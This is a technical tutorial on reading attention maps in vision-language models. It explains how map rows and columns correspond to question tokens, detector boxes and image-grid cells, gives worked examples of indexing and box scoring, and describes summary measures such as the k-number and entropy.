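# Linking attention maps to question words and image regions in vision-language models

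## What an attention map is and what its rows and columns stand for

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. One standard use is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about an image. While computing an answer, the model produces large tables of numbers called attention maps. Each row and each column stands for one unit of the input, either a piece of text or a part of the image, and each number is the weight with which one unit draws on another. Analysts use these maps to find out which word in the question the model linked to which object in the image.

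*VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) uses a small VLM's wrong answer to introduce an interactive tool for browsing attention maps. The model was given a photo with a knife near the bottom and asked, "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" It answered yes.

### From question and photo to answer

The model works on tokens rather than directly on words and pixels. A tokenizer cuts the question into words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and adds a special marker at each end. If every word stays whole, the knife question becomes 13 tokens. For the image, the small VLM uses an object detector, a separate network that draws rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the things it finds. Each box becomes one visual token.

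The model then converts every token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. For text, it looks up the embedding in a table learned in training. For a box, it combines 2,048 numbers that describe the object's appearance with the box's four coordinates.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes information from other tokens into every embedding. The vector for "knife" starts the same for any photo, but by the last layer it may contain information about which object in this photo is the knife and where it lies. Inside a layer, several attention heads do this mixing in parallel, each with its own attention map. The small VLM has four heads per layer and computes 136 maps for a single question.

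To choose an answer, a small network takes the final vector of the marker at the front of the question and assigns a probability to each of the most frequent answers in the training data. The model outputs the most probable one. Most current VLMs write their answer one token at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list.

### One row, computed by hand

The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind all these models. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into the tables Q, K and V, they give

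$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. The attention map is the softmax part, before the multiplication by V.

Suppose the token "knife" has the query (2, 0, 2, 0) and the detector found three boxes. These numbers are invented, and real heads use longer vectors (64 numbers in the original transformer), but the steps are the same. The head takes the dot product of the query with each box's key by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by $\sqrt{4}=2$ to get a score. Softmax then raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total, here 23.80.

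| Box | Key | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife handle | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| orange | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| plate | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The last column is the row for "knife" in this head's attention map. If the three boxes have the values (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the head's output for "knife" is their weighted sum, (3.46, 0.54), which is close to the handle's value. The map contains only the weights, not the values they multiply.

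Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps vectors with many components from producing extreme scores. If the components of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, the number of components in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a range where its gradients are so small that the model hardly learns.

Softmax is applied to each row separately, so the entries in a row are shares that sum to 1. If the detector had missed the knife, the row for "knife" would still spread its full weight over the boxes that were detected. The map is not symmetric. A weight of 0.844 from "knife" to the handle does not determine the weight from the handle to "knife", which is computed from a different query and key and normalized in a different row.

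Each row of an attention map stands for a query token, which receives information, and each column stands for a key token, which that information comes from. A link matches one entry of the map to a readable pair, such as the word "knife" and the box around the handle.

### Which pairs a model's design allows

Some models compute entries for only some of the pairs. The small VLM in the knife example is a reduced version of *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019), which has two streams. Nine layers process the words alone and five process the objects alone, always 36 per image. Five further layers then exchange information between the streams, which is called cross-attention. In these layers, some heads let each word draw on all the objects, and others let each object draw on all the words. For the knife question, a head of the first kind has a map of 13 rows and 36 columns, and each of its 468 entries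 pairs a text token with a box.

Single-stream models put words and objects into one sequence from the start, so the knife question gives a square map of 49 rows and 49 columns. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (Bugliarello, Cotterell and colleagues, 2020) showed how such a map divides into four blocks: words drawing on words, words on objects, objects on words, and objects on objects. Each set of scores in a two-stream model corresponds to one of these blocks, but the match is exact only if both streams share their learned matrices.

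The weights differ, though, because softmax now runs over the whole row. Adding one text token with a score of 4 to the worked example lowers the handle's weight from 0.844 to 0.256, even though the handle's score is unchanged. The three boxes together now receive 0.304 of the row's total weight. Weights from single-stream and two-stream maps are therefore not directly comparable.

Most VLMs today are decoders, chatbot-style language models that also accept images. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, usually for the cells of a regular grid rather than for detected objects. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how, in Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used open model, these vectors enter the language model's input like those of any other token. According to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), the input usually starts with general instructions, followed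 by the image and then the question.

The order matters because decoders use a causal mask. They learn to predict the next token, so no token may draw on anything that comes after it. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, write the mask as a number added to each score before softmax:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

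Here $i$ is the position of the query and $j$ that of the key. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, every blocked entry gets a weight of zero. When the image comes before the text, the word "knife" can attend to every image token, but no image token can attend to "knife". The cross-modal block with image queries and text keys is therefore all zeros in every head and layer. These zeros result from the mask and give no information about the photo. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing is Understanding* that the image tokens therefore carry the same information whatever the user asks afterward.

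Putting the question before the image fills the empty block but empties the other one, because the question words can no longer attend to the image. It also tends to make answers worse. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti et al., 2026) compared the two orders in five open VLMs, and four did worse with the question first. For the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, the order made no clear difference. On NaturalBench, where one wrong answer fails a whole group of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last, even though putting the question first did change the image tokens. Their average cosine similarity to the tokens of the image alone (1 means the same direction) was 0.86, with a low of 0.62, when the question came first. It was 0.91 when the question came last, and the instructions before the image account for that difference from 1.

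Some designs apply the causal mask only to the answer. PaliGemma, the clearest case, allows full attention across the image and question, so image tokens can "lookahead" at the task and both cross-modal blocks exist (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024, *PaliGemma*). In Gemma 3, image tokens can attend freely to one another but not to a question that follows (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*). The related T5Gemma 2 first passes the image and question through an encoder with no causal mask, where image tokens can attend to the question too.

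Researchers have also relaxed the mask in models that came with one. Wang and colleagues did so during fine-tuning and report an average gain of 6.2% over 12 benchmarks. Pei and colleagues relaxed it in a model that had been trained with the mask. Letting image tokens draw on later text raised the score on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photos, from 32.0 to 38.5, but raised the score on OCR-VQA, a similar benchmark, only from 22.5 to 23.0. The missing block therefore seems to lower scores, though how much depends heavily on the task.

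A less common design keeps the image out of the text sequence. In MOSS-VL, visual tokens serve only as keys and values, and only in 12 of the decoder's 48 layers (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026). The other 36 layers handle text alone, so an analyst looking for links between words and image regions can skip them.

### Names for the two directions

The literature has no settled names for the two cross-modal directions, and the same phrase can mean opposite things in two papers. Some authors name the direction by how information flows. When the word "knife" attends to an image box, information moves from vision into language, so they call this vision-to-language. Others name it by the direction of the query, from word to image, and call the same entries text-to-image or language-to-vision.

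*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022), another tool for browsing maps, belongs to the first camp. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, belong to the second. They read only the last text token's row in each map, reasoning that in a decoder this token can draw on the whole sentence before it. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) also names the query first.

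| Name | Used by | Query side (row) | Key side (column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| vision-to-language | Jaunet and colleagues; Aflalo and colleagues | word | image part |
| text-to-image | Kang and colleagues | word | image part |
| language to vision | Tan and Bansal | word | image part |
| T to V | *Process then Retrieve* | word | image part |
| language-to-vision | Jaunet and colleagues; Aflalo and colleagues | image part | word |
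| visual-to-textual | Pei and colleagues | image part | word |

The labels are most confusing between LXMERT and VisQA, because VisQA displays a version of LXMERT but reverses LXMERT's label. Naming the query and key sides is safer. In this report, "a word draws on a region" always means that the word is on the query side and the region is on the key side.

Averages over a block need similar care, because a small mean weight can add up to a large share of a row when the block has many columns. For the 10-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2, *Process then Retrieve* reports a mean weight of 0.000255 where text rows meet image columns and 0.092 where text rows meet text columns. Each row sums to 1, and the four block averages are consistent with this only if the map has about 1,024 image tokens and 8 text tokens. A text row therefore has roughly 26% of its weight on the image.

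### Readable maps and faithful ones

A value of 0.8 at row 4, column 17 of an attention map is meaningless unless the reader knows that row 4 stands for "knife" and column 17 for a box around a handle. In 2021, after discussions with the VQA specialists among them, Jaunet and colleagues made it one of their design goals that an expert should be able to tie every element of a map to a word of the question or a box in the image.

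The tool's designers wanted this because VLMs take shortcuts. A model asked for the color of a banana may answer "yellow" whatever the photo shows, because that answer was usually right in training. If the word "banana" never attends to the box containing the banana, the analyst has reason to suspect a shortcut. The tool assumes that a model's attention shows the steps of its reasoning, which its designers call a working hypothesis. Vaswani and colleagues were similarly cautious in 2017, writing that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

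A map can be readable even if the hypothesis is false. A map is plausible if it looks sensible to a person, for example when the word "knife" attends to the image region showing the knife, and faithful if it reflects what the model's output depended on. A tidy map also doesn't mean the answer is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how focused a model's attention was and whether it answered correctly.

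Abhinandan and colleagues describe a case where a position attends to the image but accuracy does not depend on that attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B with the question last, the position that produces the answer puts an average of up to 9.4% of its attention on the image in one layer. When they blocked all of that position's attention to the image, in every layer, accuracy on 250 yes/no items did not change. Blocking its attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, a fair amount given that the unmodified model got only 58.8% right. A heatmap of the answer position's attention over the photo could therefore look reasonable and still show weights that made no measurable difference. The image probably still mattered, since the question tokens had already drawn information from it and could pass that information on.

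## Matching rows and columns to words, boxes and pixels

Before interpreting a link between "knife" and the box around the handle, an analyst has to extract the attention map from the software, find which rows and columns belong to the question and which to the image, and work out which part of the photo each image column represents. Most mistakes in these steps raise no error message and produce a heatmap of the right shape with the highlight in the wrong place.

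### Getting the weights out

The fast code that runs most VLMs never stores a complete attention map. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to the Transformers library, all of the library's attention code performs the same computation. The basic version, "eager", holds the full matrix in memory. Faster versions such as FlashAttention process the matrix in small blocks and keep only the weighted sums, so they have no map to return. A request for the maps can then return an empty entry for every layer.

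The usual remedy is to load the model with the eager setting. In a multimodal model, each component can have its own setting, so the language model can switch to eager while the image encoder stays on fast code. For each layer, the library then returns an array with four axes: the input's place in the batch, the head, the query token and the key token. The values are the weights after softmax, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. When the model writes an answer, the library returns one set of these arrays per generated token. Arrays in the first set have a row for every prompt token. Those in later sets have a single row, because the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens and computes a query only for the new token.

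Eager code adds little time. *VisConf* (2026) compared it with FlashAttention-2 by replaying identical outputs of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 120 prompts. Eager code with extraction took 0.99 times as long as FlashAttention-2 with 8 candidate answers per prompt, 1.01 times as long with 16 and 1.18 times as long with 32. In *AnswerMap* (2026), a paper on explaining VLM answers, a single attention map took 0.07 seconds on one A100 GPU for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.38 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model.

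Memory is the tighter limit. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, tested whether VLMs can match furniture diagrams to video, using prompts of up to 11,000 tokens. An attention map for a prompt of that length has 121 million entries. Qwen3-VL-8B, whose attention they analyzed, has 32 heads in each of 36 layers, so at two bytes per entry all the maps would take about 279 gigabytes. They needed only the last prompt token's row, which they computed in six of the layers from that token's query and all the keys.

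Rebuilding a row by hand requires reproducing every step of the model's own computation. Qwen3-VL rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the dot product has to use the rotated vectors. The model also has 32 query heads but only 8 key heads, and each key head serves four consecutive query heads. With heads numbered from 0, query head 5 uses key head 1. Code that repeats the whole list of key heads four times would pair it with key head 5 instead, and the resulting row would still sum to 1 and look normal.

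The choice of tokens in the softmax also matters. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, rebuild part of one layer's map to find which object a robot arm is heading for. This takes 0.8 milliseconds per query, but the formula they give normalizes over image tokens only. The result can rank objects but can't show how much of a row's weight went to the image, because a row with 2% of its weight there and a row with 60% would both sum to 1 after this step.

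Two quick tests catch most of these faults. First, on a short prompt, a rebuilt row should match the eager one up to rounding. Second, in a decoder with an ordinary causal mask, every entry above the diagonal should be zero, so the first token's row should be a 1 followed by zeros. The library has returned Llama 2 maps that fail the second test because its default fast code left the mask out of them. Hugging Face also warns that using a custom attention function without a matching mask function can silently drop the mask.

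### Finding the image in the sequence

The image columns are already separate in the cross-modal maps of a two-stream model, but in a decoder they lie inside one long sequence and have to be located. Liu, Zhang and Xiao did this in Qwen models by scanning the input for the markers that open and close each image. In InternVL, another family of open models, they scanned for the special token that fills every image position. Their prompts contained many images, so they also relied on the images' order, with video frames first and diagrams after them.

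If the $m$ visual tokens start at position $s$, the image columns run from $s$ to $s+m-1$. The opening marker is not part of the image, so $s$ is the position after it. In the original LLaVA code, the list of input tokens contains a single placeholder for the image, which the model later expands into 576 visual tokens. This shifts every word after the placeholder by 575 positions, so a word at position 50 of the list has its row at position 625 of the map.

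### Joining word pieces

Tokenizers split uncommon words into smaller tokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a text-only transformer, and found that about 8% of the words in their data were split. To turn token maps into word maps, they added the columns of each split word and averaged its rows.

Suppose the tokenizer splits "corkscrew" into "cork" and "screw", and the word "drawer" gives 0.30 of its attention to "cork" and 0.20 to "screw". Both weights are in the same row, so the attention to "corkscrew" is their sum, 0.50. Averaging them would give 0.25, which is too low because it depends on how many pieces the tokenizer split the word into.

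Rows work differently because each piece has its own full row. Suppose the row for "cork" puts 0.8 of its weight on the corkscrew's box and 0.2 on a bottle, while the row for "screw" puts 0.4 on the corkscrew and 0.6 on the bottle. Adding the rows gives 1.2 and 0.8, a total of 2. Averaging them gives 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1 like any other row. But the average hides that the two pieces put most of their weight on different objects, so it's worth looking at the separate rows when a link seems weak.

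Some analysts represent a word by one of its pieces. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses the vector of the first piece, which suits BERT because every piece can attend to all the others. In a decoder, the last piece is the better choice, because the causal mask prevents "cork" from attending to the piece after it, and its row is therefore identical for "corkscrew" and "corkboard".

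Character positions are safer than text search for finding the tokens that make up a word. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so a search for the exact token "knife" may find nothing. A word that occurs twice in the question has two sets of rows, which can differ a good deal in a decoder because the later occurrence can attend to more text.

The analyst has to decide whether to keep the columns for special markers and punctuation. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of the attention goes to the marker that separates and ends texts. Clark and colleagues ignored this marker and the one at the front when they looked for the word that each word attends to most, and for most heads this barely changed the accuracy. Removing columns never changes how the remaining ones rank within a row.

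Dropping a marker's column can change how strong a link looks, though. For example, a row might have 0.60 on the end marker, 0.30 on "knife" and 0.10 on "top". If the analyst drops the marker and rescales the rest to sum to 1, "knife" rises to 0.75. The analyst can avoid this by leaving the weights unscaled or by printing the removed share next to the map. Deleting the rows of markers and formatting tokens can remove the rows closest to the answer. In the small VLM from the knife example, the answer comes from the front marker. In a decoder, the last row of the prompt produces the first token of the answer, and that row often belongs to a piece of chat formatting.

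### Detector boxes

Matching columns to the image is simple with an object detector, because every column has a box with known coordinates. An analyst only has to check whether those coordinates are in pixels or in fractions of the image's width and height.

The labels are less reliable because a caption such as "knife" next to a column is the detector's guess. The small VLM never receives this label, so a wrong one misleads the person reading the map but doesn't change the model's input. Looking at the cropped region shows whether the label is right. Jaunet and colleagues point out that faults in the detector and in human annotations show up only when someone inspects individual examples. If the detector misses an object, the map has no column for it and can't show any link to it.

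Detectors also tend to draw several boxes around one object. If two boxes outline the same knife with weights of 0.30 each and an orange has 0.40, the orange has the largest single entry even though the knife received 0.60 in total. The columns of near-duplicate boxes can be added together, like those for pieces of one word. The usual measure for spotting these boxes is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It can also be used to match a detector's box to one that a person drew.

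### From token index to pixels

*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) notes that each visual token in most current VLMs corresponds to one cell of the image grid. The encoder also mixes content between cells, so a token can contain information from outside its own cell. In LLaVA-1.5, a simple case, the encoder divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 24 rows of 24 cells, or 576 tokens, ordered row by row from the top left.

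For a grid with $R$ rows and $C$ columns, the token at position $j$ of the sequence has the row $r$ and column $c$

$$k = j - s, \qquad r = \lfloor k / C \rfloor, \qquad c = k \bmod C$$

where all counts start from 0. If the encoder's input is $W$ pixels wide and $H$ high, the token's rectangle runs from $cW/C$ to $(c+1)W/C$ across and from $rH/R$ to $(r+1)H/R$ down.

These are pixels of the encoder's input, and the original photo usually had another size and shape. Resizing multiplies coordinates by a factor, while padding and cropping shift them. However many such steps there are, the result has the form $x_{\text{in}} = a_x x + b_x$, and likewise for $y$. The way back is

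$$x = \frac{x_{\text{in}} - b_x}{a_x}, \qquad y = \frac{y_{\text{in}} - b_y}{a_y}$$

A photo of 640 by 480 pixels can reach a 336 by 336 encoder in three common ways:

| Preparation | $x_{\text{in}}$ | $y_{\text{in}}$ | One cell in the photo | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad to a square, then shrink | $0.525x$ | $0.525y + 42$ | 26.7 × 26.7 pixels | the top 3 and bottom 3 grid rows are padding |
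| Shrink, then crop the middle | $0.7x - 56$ | $0.7y$ | 20 × 20 pixels | 80 pixels are lost on the left and on the right |
| Stretch to a square | $0.525x$ | $0.7y$ | 26.7 × 20 pixels | shapes are distorted |

Which row applies depends on the preprocessing settings of the run that produced the map, and the model's name alone isn't enough to determine them. For LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's original code pads the photo, while some other software crops it.

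The analyst draws a heatmap by arranging the $m$ weights in the grid and enlarging it to the size of the photo. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, draw a separate map for every token of the answer. Tools often smooth the result. *LVLM-Interpret* (2024), an interactive viewer, uses bilinear interpolation, which blends neighboring cells into a continuous picture. Any detail smaller than a cell comes from the smoothing, because each cell has only one weight.

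### Merged cells, flexible grids and tiles

Gemma 3 merges patches before the language model receives them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how its encoder divides an 896 by 896 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, 4,096 in total, and pools them into 256 tokens. The tokens form a 16 by 16 grid, and each one represents a block of 4 by 4 patches, 56 pixels on a side. The standard software stretches the 640 by 480 photo to a square, so each token covers 40 by 30 pixels of the original.

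Models in the Qwen family roughly keep the photo's shape. Qwen2.5-VL rounds each side to a multiple of 28 pixels, cuts the photo into 14-pixel patches and merges each two-by-two block into one token. The same photo becomes 644 by 476 pixels and yields 17 rows of 23 tokens, or 391 in all. Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches and yields 15 rows of 20, or 300 tokens. Very large or small photos are resized first to stay within a limit on total pixels. The software reports the grid in patches before merging, which is 34 by 46 for Qwen2.5-VL here, so $C$ in the formula is half of 46, or 23.

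A shortcut that works for LLaVA-1.5 fails on such grids. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) arranges $N$ image columns in a square with $\sqrt{N}$ cells to a side. With 391 tokens, the square root is not a whole number, and the code stops with an error. A picture of 1,008 by 448 pixels is a worse case, because the code would scramble the image without raising an error. Qwen2.5-VL gives this picture 16 rows of 36 tokens, and the code would arrange those 576 tokens in a square of 24 by 24.

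LLaVA-NeXT divides a large photo into tiles of 336 pixels and adds a small overview of the whole. The overview's 576 tokens come first, followed by the tiles' tokens, which are joined into one large grid with most of the padding removed and a marker added at the end of every row. For the 640 by 480 photo, the large grid has 36 rows of 48 cells. The marker adds one position to each row, so $C$ is 49, and a token with $c = 48$ is a marker that corresponds to no part of the photo. Every spot in the photo has one token in the overview and another in the large grid. The two grids have different cell sizes, so it is best to score them separately.

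InternVL also uses tiles but keeps the tokens of each tile together, 256 at a time, and puts the overview at the end. With $n$ tiles side by side, token $k$ belongs to tile $t = \lfloor k/256 \rfloor$ and has the place $q = k \bmod 256$ within it. Its row and column in the whole picture are

$$r = 16\lfloor t/n \rfloor + \lfloor q/16 \rfloor, \qquad c = 16\,(t \bmod n) + (q \bmod 16)$$

No formula of this kind exists for models with a resampler, a small network that condenses the image into a fixed number of tokens (32 in BLIP-2). Each of these tokens can draw on every patch, so its column doesn't correspond to a particular rectangle in the image. An analyst can use the resampler's own attention map to trace a token back to patches. If "knife" has a weight of 0.3 on a token, and that token has a weight of 0.5 on one patch, multiplying the two adds 0.15 to the patch's total for "knife". The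 result is an estimate from two maps and is less trustworthy than a direct reading.

*AnswerMap* cuts the photo into horizontal and vertical strips and asks the model about each strip alone. The resulting map is already in pixels, so it needs no conversion. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs of the model and measures something other than attention.

### From grid cells to boxes

A grid gives a weight for each cell, while a link usually names an object with a box around it. Box edges rarely follow cell edges. Let $A_{r,c}$ be the weight on a cell and $f_B(r,c)$ the fraction of that cell inside box $B$. The summed weight $S_B$ and the weight per unit area $D_B$ are

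$$S_B = \sum_{r,c} A_{r,c}\, f_B(r,c), \qquad D_B = \frac{S_B}{\sum_{r,c} f_B(r,c)}$$

with area counted in cells. The any-overlap rule is cruder and counts a cell in full as soon as the box touches it.

All three are in use. Park and colleagues compute the fractional sum over each object's outline and divide by its area, so that a large or nearby object doesn't score higher just because it fills more cells. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) take the mean weight per visual token in a region, which is weight per area for whole cells, and average it over all the tokens of a reasoning step. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the any-overlap rule by labeling a patch as evidence if it overlaps any box that a person drew around the evidence for an answer. They then test how well attention ranks those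 patches above the others.

### One token and two boxes

Suppose the 640 by 480 photo shows a knife on a cutting board and is padded before going into LLaVA-1.5. The knife's box runs from 240 to 320 across and from 360 to 400 down. The board's box runs from 160 to 480 across and from 320 to 480 down, so it contains the knife's box. The first visual token is at position 35. All weights below are invented.

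In the row for "knife", column 453 has a weight of 0.030. The steps from there are:

1. The index within the image is $k = 453 - 35 = 418$.
2. Since $418 = 17 \times 24 + 10$, the cell is in row 17, column 10.
3. In the encoder's input the cell runs from 140 to 154 across and from 238 to 252 down.
4. In the photo it runs from $140/0.525 = 266.7$ to 293.3 across, and from $(238-42)/0.525 = 373.3$ to 400 down.

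The whole cell lies inside both boxes, so each box gets the full 0.030. The cell above it, column 429 of the map, has a weight of 0.010 and spans 346.7 to 373.3 vertically. The knife's box starts at 360 and covers only the lower half of this cell, so the cell adds 0.005 to the knife and 0.010 to the board.

The knife's box covers all of three cells in row 17, with weights of 0.020, 0.030 and 0.020, and half of each of three cells in row 16, with weights of 0.010 each. Its sum is $0.070 + 0.015 = 0.085$. The board's box covers 72 cells. The full weights of the six cells above total 0.100, and the other 66 cells have weights of 0.001 each, so the board's sum is 0.166.

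| | Knife | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Area in cells | 4.5 | 72 |
| Summed weight | 0.085 | 0.166 |
| Weight per cell of area | 0.0189 | 0.0023 |
| Cells touched | 6 | 72 |
| Summed weight, any-overlap rule | 0.100 | 0.166 |

Summed attention weight links the word "knife" to the board, but weight per area links it to the knife, where the value is about eight times higher. The sum favors the board because the board is larger. If attention were spread evenly over the photo, the board's sum would be 16 times the knife's, and a box around the whole photo would have a larger sum than either.

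Dividing by area has the opposite bias. A box drawn tightly around the one cell with 0.030 would outscore the knife, although it contains only part of the knife. A narrow lead is therefore suspect. Park and colleagues add up several recent video frames and accept a winner only if it leads by a set margin. Otherwise, their system treats every object as an obstacle.

The any-overlap rule enlarges small boxes most. The knife grows from 4.5 cells to 6, while the board stays the same size. A box of 10 by 10 pixels on a corner where four cells meet would grow 28-fold. When the rule is used to label evidence, as in *Seeing but Not Believing*, a small object's cells are mostly background, so attention that falls exactly on the object can look less accurate than it is.

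Overlap between boxes affects all three scores. Just over half of the board's 0.166 comes from the knife lying on it. Without the knife's area, the board has 0.081 over 67.5 cells, or 0.0012 per cell, about half its earlier density. The two sums add up to 0.251, more than the 0.166 that the cells hold in total, so they can't be treated as shares of that total. Assigning each cell to only one object would prevent this. Kang, Han and colleagues divide the visual tokens into 16 to 128 separate regions by visual similarity, which rules out overlap, but the regions may not match any named object. Park and colleagues keep the overlap on purpose, because a partly hidden object would otherwise lose its cells to whatever is in front of it.

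Liu, Chen and colleagues divide a region's mean weight per token by the mean over the whole input, so that scores can be compared between prompts of different lengths. In a prompt of 640 tokens, the mean over the whole input is 1/640. By this measure, the knife's cells have about 12 times the average attention and the board's about 1.5 times.

### Index errors and how to catch them

The best way to catch indexing errors is to test with an artificial image. The analyst paints one bright cell on a plain gray background, runs the model with and without the cell, and finds the visual token whose vector changes most. The formulas should map that token's index back to the painted cell. Vectors are a better test than attention weights because words may not attend to the bright cell. If the encoder's mixing blurs the result, the analyst can compare the patches before the first encoder layer, where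 only the painted one differs.

The cell's position matters. Take an InternVL image of four tiles, two by two, which gives a grid of 32 by 32, and paint the cell in row 5, column 20. It lies in the top right tile and has the index $256 + 5 \times 16 + 4 = 340$. Each common mistake moves it to a different place:

| Mistake in the code | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 |
| Index one too high | 5 | 21 |
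| Rows and columns swapped | 20 | 5 |
| Tiles placed downward first, then across | 21 | 4 |
| Tile boundaries ignored | 10 | 20 |
| Overview expected at the start | 5 | 4 |

A cell in the top left corner would stay in the same place under three of these five mistakes, and any cell on the diagonal would hide a swap of rows and columns. Repeating the test with a wide image helps, because a square grid also hides a mix-up between the number of rows and the number of columns.

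A shift by one is the hardest error to notice because it moves the highlight by only a single cell. It happens when code counts the opening marker as part of the image, and it can also happen when the model's encoder adds a summary token, as some do. Liu, Zhang and Xiao removed one such token per tile when they read the output of InternVL3.5's encoder. Leaving these tokens in place would shift the first tile by one, the second by two, and so on. The model's own code can also swap the axes. An early version of InternVL's merging step left the grid transposed, and later versions print a warning about it.

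Cleaning up a map can also remove a true link. When a cell has more than ten times the weight of each of its neighbors, Liu, Chen and colleagues replace its weight with the neighbors' average, reasoning that real evidence forms clusters. This filter could erase an object that fits inside one cell, so a box score for small objects should use the weights from before the filter.

With real photos, the analyst can also keep the question unchanged and swap in a blank image or an unrelated photo. A map that follows the photo should change. *AnswerMap* applied both controls to its own maps. It scored them by the probability that a map ranks the cell the model itself points to above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. The maps scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on the right photo, 0.500 on a blank image and 0.475 on a swapped one. The best attention layer of Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 0.380 on the same photos.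 The paper attributes this to most of its attention going to tokens unrelated to the question. A misplaced grid can also lower the score, so the analyst needs to run the painted-cell test before drawing any conclusion about the model.

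## Finding the maps worth reading among hundreds

Once the rows and columns have labels, an analyst can read any entry of any map, but there are too many entries to read them all. The small VLM from the knife example computes 136 maps because its five cross-modal layers contain four attention steps each, its other 14 layers contain one each, and every step has four heads. For the knife question, these maps hold about 80,000 numbers:

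| Query side and key side | Maps | Size of each | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| words on words | 56 | 13 × 13 | 9,464 |
| objects on objects | 40 | 36 × 36 | 51,840 |
| words on objects | 20 | 13 × 36 | 9,360 |
| objects on words | 20 | 36 × 13 | 9,360 |
| Total | 136 | | 80,024 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 maps, according to *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026). With 576 visual tokens and a 13-token question, these maps contain 7.7 million entries in which a question token attends to an image cell, compared with 9,360 in the small VLM. Tools therefore reduce each map to a single number, and the reader opens only the maps whose number stands out.

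### The k-number

Jaunet and colleagues summarize maps with the k-number, which measures how few entries hold most of a row's attention. The idea comes from Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, who counted the smallest number of entries whose weights add up to 0.90. They found that transformer heads in the first layers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers average over smaller groups. VisQA divides the count by the length of the row. If $a_{(1)} \ge a_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge a_{(n)}$ are the weights of a row in descending order, the k-number in percent is

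$$k = \frac{100}{n}\,\min\Big\{m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_{(i)} \ge 0.9\Big\}$$

A row over 36 boxes might have 0.80 on the knife handle, 0.12 on the plate and the remaining 0.08 spread over the other 34 boxes. The two largest weights add up to 0.92, which passes the 0.90 threshold, so the row's k-number is $k = 2/36$, or 5.6%. In a uniform row, every box has a weight of 1/36. Thirty-two boxes add up to only 0.889, so it takes 33 to pass the threshold, and the k-number is 91.7%.

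Entropy is the more common measure of focus. Divided by its largest possible value, it runs from 0 for a row with all its weight on one entry to 1 for a uniform row:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \ln a_i$$

The two measures agree on the extremes and can disagree in between:

| Row over 36 boxes | Boxes needed for 90% | k-number | Entropy | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.12 on two boxes, the rest even | 2 | 5.6% | 0.26 | 0.80 |
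| 0.125 on each of eight boxes | 8 | 22.2% | 0.58 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 on one box, the rest even | 28 | 77.8% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| even over all boxes | 33 | 91.7% | 1.00 | 0.028 |

In the third row, one box has more than 50 times the weight of any other, which most readers would call a clear link. But its k-number is close to that of the uniform row, because the last 30% of the attention has to come from 27 weak boxes. Its entropy differs from that of the uniform row but is the same as that of the row spread evenly over eight boxes. An analyst looking for links between one word and one object should also check the largest weight.

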